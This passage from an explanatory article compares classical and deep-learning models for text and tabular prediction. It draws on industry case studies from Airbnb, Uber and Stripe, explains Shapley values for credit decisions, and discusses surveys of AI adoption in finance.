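Word-count models are usually somewhat less accurate than a fine-tuned network. *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification* (2026) reports an F1 of 87.0 for the best word-count model on 16,000 diplomatic cables and 89.3 for BERT, a network similar to RoBERTa. Tuning the word-count model took about six minutes without a graphics processor. Whether the 2.3-point gain justifies the extra computation depends on how much harm a missed secret document would do.

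The model that takes the least computation to run may need the most labels. In *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), separate word-count classifiers for six tasks averaged 89.9% accuracy, compared with 84.2% for one fine-tuned network with 421 million weights. But each classifier works only for the question it was trained on, so a new question requires a new set of labelled texts. The network takes the question and the possible answers as part of its input.

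Labels can cost more than computation. *Best of Both Worlds* (2026), a study from Walmart, fine-tuned RoBERTa on 21,000 survey responses and compared it with GPT-3.5. RoBERTa was more accurate, with an F1 of 96 against 79, and classified 10,000 responses in 12 minutes, while GPT-3.5 took 340. However, the study put the cost of human labelling at about $11,000, while GPT-3.5 classified the responses for $16.

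### Distillation

Distillation reduces the running cost by training a small model, the student, to imitate a large one, the teacher. For a text classifier, the procedure is:

1. Collect texts from the task, which need no labels.
2. Have the large model label them.
3. Train the small model on these labels.
4. Use the small model for all later texts.

If the teacher model outputs probabilities, the student model can learn from those instead of single labels. Probabilities of 70% business and 30% technology give the student more information about an article than the label "business" alone. On the news topics, DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT, took 108 milliseconds per article compared with BERT's 197, and its F1 was only 0.3 points lower.

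Distillation can also replace most of the human labelling. At the prices above, GPT-4o could label 21,000 news articles for about $6. DistilBERT saves $270 per million articles, so it would recover the cost of those labels after about 21,000 articles. Recovering the cost of $11,000 of human labels would take about 41 million articles. A week of an engineer's work, at an assumed $4,000, would add 15 million articles in either case, so a firm with only a few thousand texts to classify may as well keep using the large model.

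The student also learns the teacher's mistakes. GPT-4o had an F1 of 87.9 on the news topics, and a network trained on its labels would probably score about the same, well below the 94.1 that DistilBERT reached with 120,000 human labels. Having people check a sample of GPT-4o's labels would at least show how often they are wrong.

A distilled model can also take a lot of computation to run. Zschache and Hartwig tested models of 8 to 70 billion weights distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that reasons in writing before it answers. The distilled models did the same, sometimes producing 50 to 200 extra tokens for a one-word answer. They used more energy than any other models in the comparison and were less accurate than the ordinary language models.

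## What companies and practitioners use

Companies such as Airbnb, Uber and Stripe have compared tree-based models with neural networks on tables with around a billion rows or more, far larger than those in public benchmarks. Companies replace a working system only if the improvement seems worth the effort, so their accounts of these tests also cover speed, maintenance and cost.

### Airbnb's search results

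When a guest searches Airbnb, a model ranks the available homes by how likely the guest is to book them. The first version was a hand-written scoring formula. Replacing it with boosted trees brought one of the largest increases in bookings in the company's history, but further changes to the trees eventually stopped helping. Haldar, Abdool and colleagues (2018), in *Applying Deep Learning To Airbnb Search*, describe how Airbnb's team then moved to neural networks.

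The team first tried complicated custom designs, then abandoned them. When it fed a network the same columns as the trees, training stalled because some values were far outside the range a network handles well. Those values had not caused problems for the trees. The first network to go live had one hidden layer of 32 units and brought in no more bookings than the trees.

The first clear gain came from a new training goal. The network learned from pairs of homes that the same guest had seen, one booked and one not, instead of predicting separately whether the guest would book each home. Each pair was weighted by how much swapping the two homes would change a score for the whole list. That score gives the booked home a value of log 2 / log(1 + position), which is 1 in first place, 0.63 in second, 0.301 in ninth and 0.289 in tenth. Moving it from second to first therefore counts about 30 times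 as much as moving it from tenth to ninth. Boosted trees can use the same kind of goal, so this gain was not specific to deep learning.

At this stage, a newer version of the boosted trees did about as well as the network on test data. For a while the team fed the outputs of the trees and of another model into the network. It then replaced this setup with a plain network with two hidden layers, trained on ten times as much data, or 1.7 billion pairs. This network had 195 inputs and, apart from its embeddings, only about 35,000 weights. The team could train on this much data because it had found that its graphics processors were idle about three-quarters of the time, waiting for data, and fixing this made training 17 times as fast.

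Haldar and colleagues report strong gains in bookings but show them only on a chart, and they don't say how boosted trees would have done with the larger training set. Preparing the inputs for a network also exposed errors, such as monthly prices recorded as daily ones. Correcting these errors would help any model, so some of the improvement may have come from cleaner data.

### Arrival times at Uber

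Uber's routing engine estimates a journey time by finding the best route on a map and adding up the expected time for each stretch of road. Drivers may take other roads or spend time looking for parking, so a second model predicts the error in this estimate. For several years, Uber used boosted trees, built with XGBoost, for this second model. Uber says that enlarging the XGBoost model and its training data eventually became "untenable", while neural networks were easier to scale up. The replacement had to be significantly more accurate and respond within a few milliseconds.

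*DeeprETA* (Hu, Binaykiya and colleagues, 2022) compared XGBoost with several neural networks, using about 1.4 billion requests for training and later ones for testing. The inputs were ordinary tabular data, such as the time, start and end points, trip type and traffic speeds. The table shows how much each method reduced the routing engine's error.

| Method | Average error | Median error | 95th percentile of error |
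|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 5.07% | 1.79% | 5.98% |
| ResNet | 7.39% | 6.19% | 7.27% |
| Network designed to resemble a tree ensemble | 7.58% | 6.12% | 7.56% |
| Uber's final network | 7.83% | 6.25% | 7.99% |

The final network's average error was 2.9% lower than XGBoost's. In two weeks of tests on live requests, its error was 2.7% lower for rides and 2.9% lower for deliveries. The ResNet, a fairly standard design, achieved 84% of the improvement over XGBoost in the first test, so switching to a neural network mattered more than the special features of Uber's design.

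This comparison is cleaner than Airbnb's because every method had the same training requests. However, Uber trained a separate XGBoost model for each large region, so each model used only part of the data, while the network used all of it. The team also tried seven kinds of network before choosing one.

A 2.9% improvement can justify a new system at a company as large as Uber. Hu and colleagues estimate that cutting the error by even a few per cent is worth tens of millions of dollars a year to the company. If the value is proportional to the number of trips, a taxi firm a thousand times smaller would gain tens of thousands of dollars a year, which might not cover one engineer's salary.

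A standard transformer was the most accurate but too slow to meet the speed limit, because it compares every input with every other. In Uber's example, with 40 inputs of eight numbers each, this takes 12,800 operations, compared with 2,560 for the simplified version the company adopted. The final network has about 141 million weights, but over 99% of them are in lookup tables, and one prediction uses only about 0.25% of the total. Its median response time is 3.25 milliseconds.

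### Fraud detection at Stripe

Stripe processes online payments, and its Radar system decides in less than 100 milliseconds whether each one looks fraudulent, based on more than 1,000 characteristics. Until mid-2022, Radar combined XGBoost with a deep network. Stripe then moved to a network alone. According to the company's *How we built it*, XGBoost was hard to train in parallel, which slowed down experiments, and it did not work well at Stripe's scale with newer techniques such as embeddings and transfer learning, which reuses what a model has learned on another task.

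But removing the XGBoost trees without other changes would have lowered recall, the share of fraud that the system catches, by 1.5%. That would have let through up to 15 more of the roughly 1,000 fraudulent payments in every million. Stripe considered this unacceptable, so its engineers first redesigned the network as several parallel branches whose outputs are added together, and only then dropped XGBoost.

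Training time fell by more than 85%, to under two hours, so engineers could run several experiments in a working day. Stripe gives no figure comparing the new network's accuracy with that of the old combination, so the measured benefit is faster development.

Stripe also says that more training data greatly improved the network, but had not done the same for XGBoost. It reports that ten times as many transactions still brought significant gains. This is close to the usual claim about deep learning and data scale, and it involves tabular data, but Stripe does not publish learning curves for both methods. Stripe's later guide, *Optimizing payments at scale*, says that the training set for its fraud model has since grown from roughly 800 million transactions to more than 11 billion.

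In May 2025, Stripe announced a foundation model trained on tens of billions of transactions. Stripe reported that the model raised the detection rate for card-testing attacks on large businesses by 64%. In these attacks, criminals try many stolen cards to see which ones work. A detection rate cannot exceed 100%, so the earlier models must have missed at least 39% of these attacks.

According to The Stack, Gautam Kedia, who leads applied machine learning at Stripe, said it "wasn't obvious" that methods from language models would work on payments. Payments have fewer distinct tokens than language and fewer rules resembling grammar. But they come in a sequence, and a card-testing attack is a pattern across many payments. A table with one row per payment shows that pattern only if someone has designed columns for it, such as the number of cards recently used from the same internet address. The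 new model may therefore benefit from the order of the payments as well as their number. Stripe announced the result while promoting its products and did not compare the model with boosted trees trained on the same data.

### Columns with very many values

None of these tables is arranged like the pixels of a photograph, and Airbnb's network had only 195 inputs. The three cases therefore suggest that data scale alone can sometimes favour networks. But boosted trees won the M5 forecasting contest with up to 59 million daily sales figures. Uber had about 24 times as many training examples, which may explain the different result, but the two problems also had different inputs.

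Airbnb, Uber and Stripe all have columns with a huge number of possible values, such as places or businesses. A network can learn an embedding for each value, while people usually have to summarise such columns before boosted trees can use them well. Airbnb's engineers maintained an elaborate system that tracked bookings by neighbourhood and city for the trees. For the network, they combined the city in the search with a small map square containing the home and treated each combination as a category, and the network learned an embedding for each one during training. The learned values for San Francisco matched the engineers' knowledge of where visitors like to stay.

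Embeddings work only if there are enough examples of each value. Airbnb also tried learning one for every home, but the network overfitted because even the most popular home can be booked at most 365 times a year, and most are booked far less often. To get more data, the team trained a network to predict both bookings and long visits to a home's web page. In a live test, long visits rose by a large margin, but bookings did not rise. People also spend time on pages for homes that are too expensive, hard to understand or funny.

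A training set of more than a billion rows can thus be too small for a model to learn reliably from one of its columns. The gene experiments had a similar problem because they covered many cells but few different alterations.

### Simple methods that stayed in use

For more than a decade, Uber predicted the speed on each road by blending recent measurements with historical patterns. It kept using this simple method long after it had adopted a neural network for arrival times. Cirit, Luthra and Agrawal (2026) call the method "a very strong baseline" in *Scaling Real-Time Traffic Forecasting with a Graph-Aware Transformer*. It also needed little computation, which matters when forecasting traffic on about 100 million stretches of road every few minutes.

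In May 2026, Uber reported that it had replaced this method with a transformer after several years of work. Uber still chose the simpler option in two parts of the design. It kept the existing routing engine instead of training the whole system together. It also decided against a graph network, which would have used individual observations from connected roads but needed so much memory that Uber would have had to discard much of its data. Instead, engineers defined a fixed set of averages, such as the speed on a road in the past hour or in the surrounding region over several weeks, and the transformer learned how to combine them.

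People therefore still design features for this deep network. Stripe likewise says feature engineering is one of its biggest ways to improve Radar, and its staff study past attacks to find new signals. But Haldar and colleagues say that working out better features by hand lost its appeal after the switch. Companies often use both hand-chosen and learned features, in different proportions.

Uber's new forecasts were more accurate, but at first they made the final arrival-time estimates worse. After each weekly retraining, the network's predictions gradually became too high or too low, by amounts that varied with the city and the time of day. These small errors added up over a trip, and the models that refined the arrival-time estimates could not correct for the errors because the errors kept changing. Uber had to build another system that continuously compares the forecasts with measured travel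 times and adjusts them. In a worldwide test, the finished system improved arrival-time accuracy on long trips by 6% and raised gross bookings by $100 million a year.

In 2018 Airbnb was also still using boosted trees for medium-sized problems. Haldar and colleagues consider them about as accurate as networks on smaller problems and easier to handle. *Improving Deep Learning For Airbnb Search* (2020) covers the period after the network's first launch. The team had expected to improve the network with a "vast treasure trove" of ideas from research, but ended up completely revising its strategy.

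These accounts cannot show how often networks beat trees in industry, because a company that tries a network and keeps its trees has less reason to write about it. Airbnb, Uber and Stripe all described switches that succeeded. Haldar and colleagues are unusually open in noting that their failed attempts outnumbered the successful ones.

### Explaining a refusal

Lenders in the United States also have a legal reason to consider simple models. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people who are refused credit to specific reasons. A lender using a linear score can get those reasons directly from the calculation, since each column adds or subtracts a known number of points. With boosted trees or a network, the effect of one column depends on the others, so the lender needs an extra method to work out how much each column contributed.

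Shapley values are a popular choice. They measure how much the prediction changes when a column is added, averaged over every order in which the columns could be added. Suppose a typical applicant has a 10% risk of default. Knowing only this applicant's missed payments raises the estimate to 25%, knowing only their income raises it to 12%, and knowing both raises it to 35%.

| Order | Added by missed payments | Added by income |
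|---|---|---|
| Missed payments first | 15 points | 10 points |
| Income first | 23 points | 2 points |
| Average | 19 points | 6 points |

The two averages add up to 25 points, the full difference between this applicant and a typical one. Missed payments would be the main reason for a refusal. With 20 columns there are about a million combinations, so software usually estimates the values, although faster exact methods exist for trees.

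Such explanations can mislead when columns are related. Airbnb tried to measure each column's importance by shuffling its values between homes and seeing how much the ranking suffered. The number of rooms appeared to be one of the most important columns, but shuffling had created impossible homes, with many rooms and the price of a studio. Airbnb could learn little about real homes from the network's errors on these. Haldar and colleagues say that moving to networks made the model harder to understand. Stripe accepted the same disadvantage and built tools that show businesses which characteristics led Radar to decline a payment.

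Explanation methods are now common in finance. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 81% of firms that used AI applied some explanation method, and 64% used Shapley values. Boosted trees were the most common type of model, although a model with hundreds of trees is too complex to understand by reading it. Firms that need explanations therefore do not always choose a linear model.

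### What surveys count

In Kaggle's user surveys, which ran for several years up to 2022, respondents regularly reported using linear or logistic regression more than any other method, followed by decision trees and random forests. Respondents could select several methods, so occasional users of a method counted as much as those who relied on it for every prediction. Kaggle's users also include many students and hobbyists.

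The Bank of England's 2024 survey is closer to commercial practice. It received answers from 118 financial firms, including 50 UK banks, 19 insurers and 18 international banks. Gradient boosting accounted for 32% of the AI uses they reported. Transformers came second with 10%, closely followed by random forests and decision trees.

These percentages weight every use equally, so a model that approves every loan counts the same as one that sorts internal emails. The firms rated 62% of their uses as low importance. Large banks also influence the percentages more, since the median large UK bank reported 39 uses and the median large international bank 49, compared with nine for all firms. A third of the uses came from outside suppliers, and 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, so some may not have known which method a product contained.

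Accuracy on tabular data is only one possible reason boosted trees are so common in finance. Staff know how to use them, and a bank that has tested and approved a model may not want to repeat the process for a small gain. A company's test of two methods on its own data is better evidence of accuracy than a survey, but very few companies publish the results.

More recent surveys mostly measure the spread of chatbots and of AI agents, programs that usually use a language model to carry out tasks in several steps. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* found that generative and agentic AI were more widely used than supervised learning, in which a model is trained on examples with known answers. The survey covered 151 jurisdictions, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services*.

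This result does not mean that deep learning has replaced boosted trees for prediction, because supervised learning includes both boosted trees and most of the networks they compete with. The most common uses of AI in the Cambridge survey were internal, such as automating processes (79%) and visualising data (75%). The centre suggests that generative AI may have spread faster because suppliers sell it ready-made, while a prediction model has to be built.

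The totals also depend on whether a survey counts firms or models. A bank with twenty boosted-tree models and one chatbot uses trees twenty times as often as deep learning, but a count of firms adds one to each total. The chatbot does use deep learning, but we can't infer from it which method the bank would choose to predict defaults.

In the 2026 edition of the Bank of England's survey, 86% of UK financial firms had adopted AI, up from 75% in 2024 (Jakubowski, 2026, *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*). According to a Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), about 100 firms completed the whole questionnaire, and 80% of respondents had deployed AI agents.

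Outside finance, *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of firms used AI, but about nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. The executives themselves used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.
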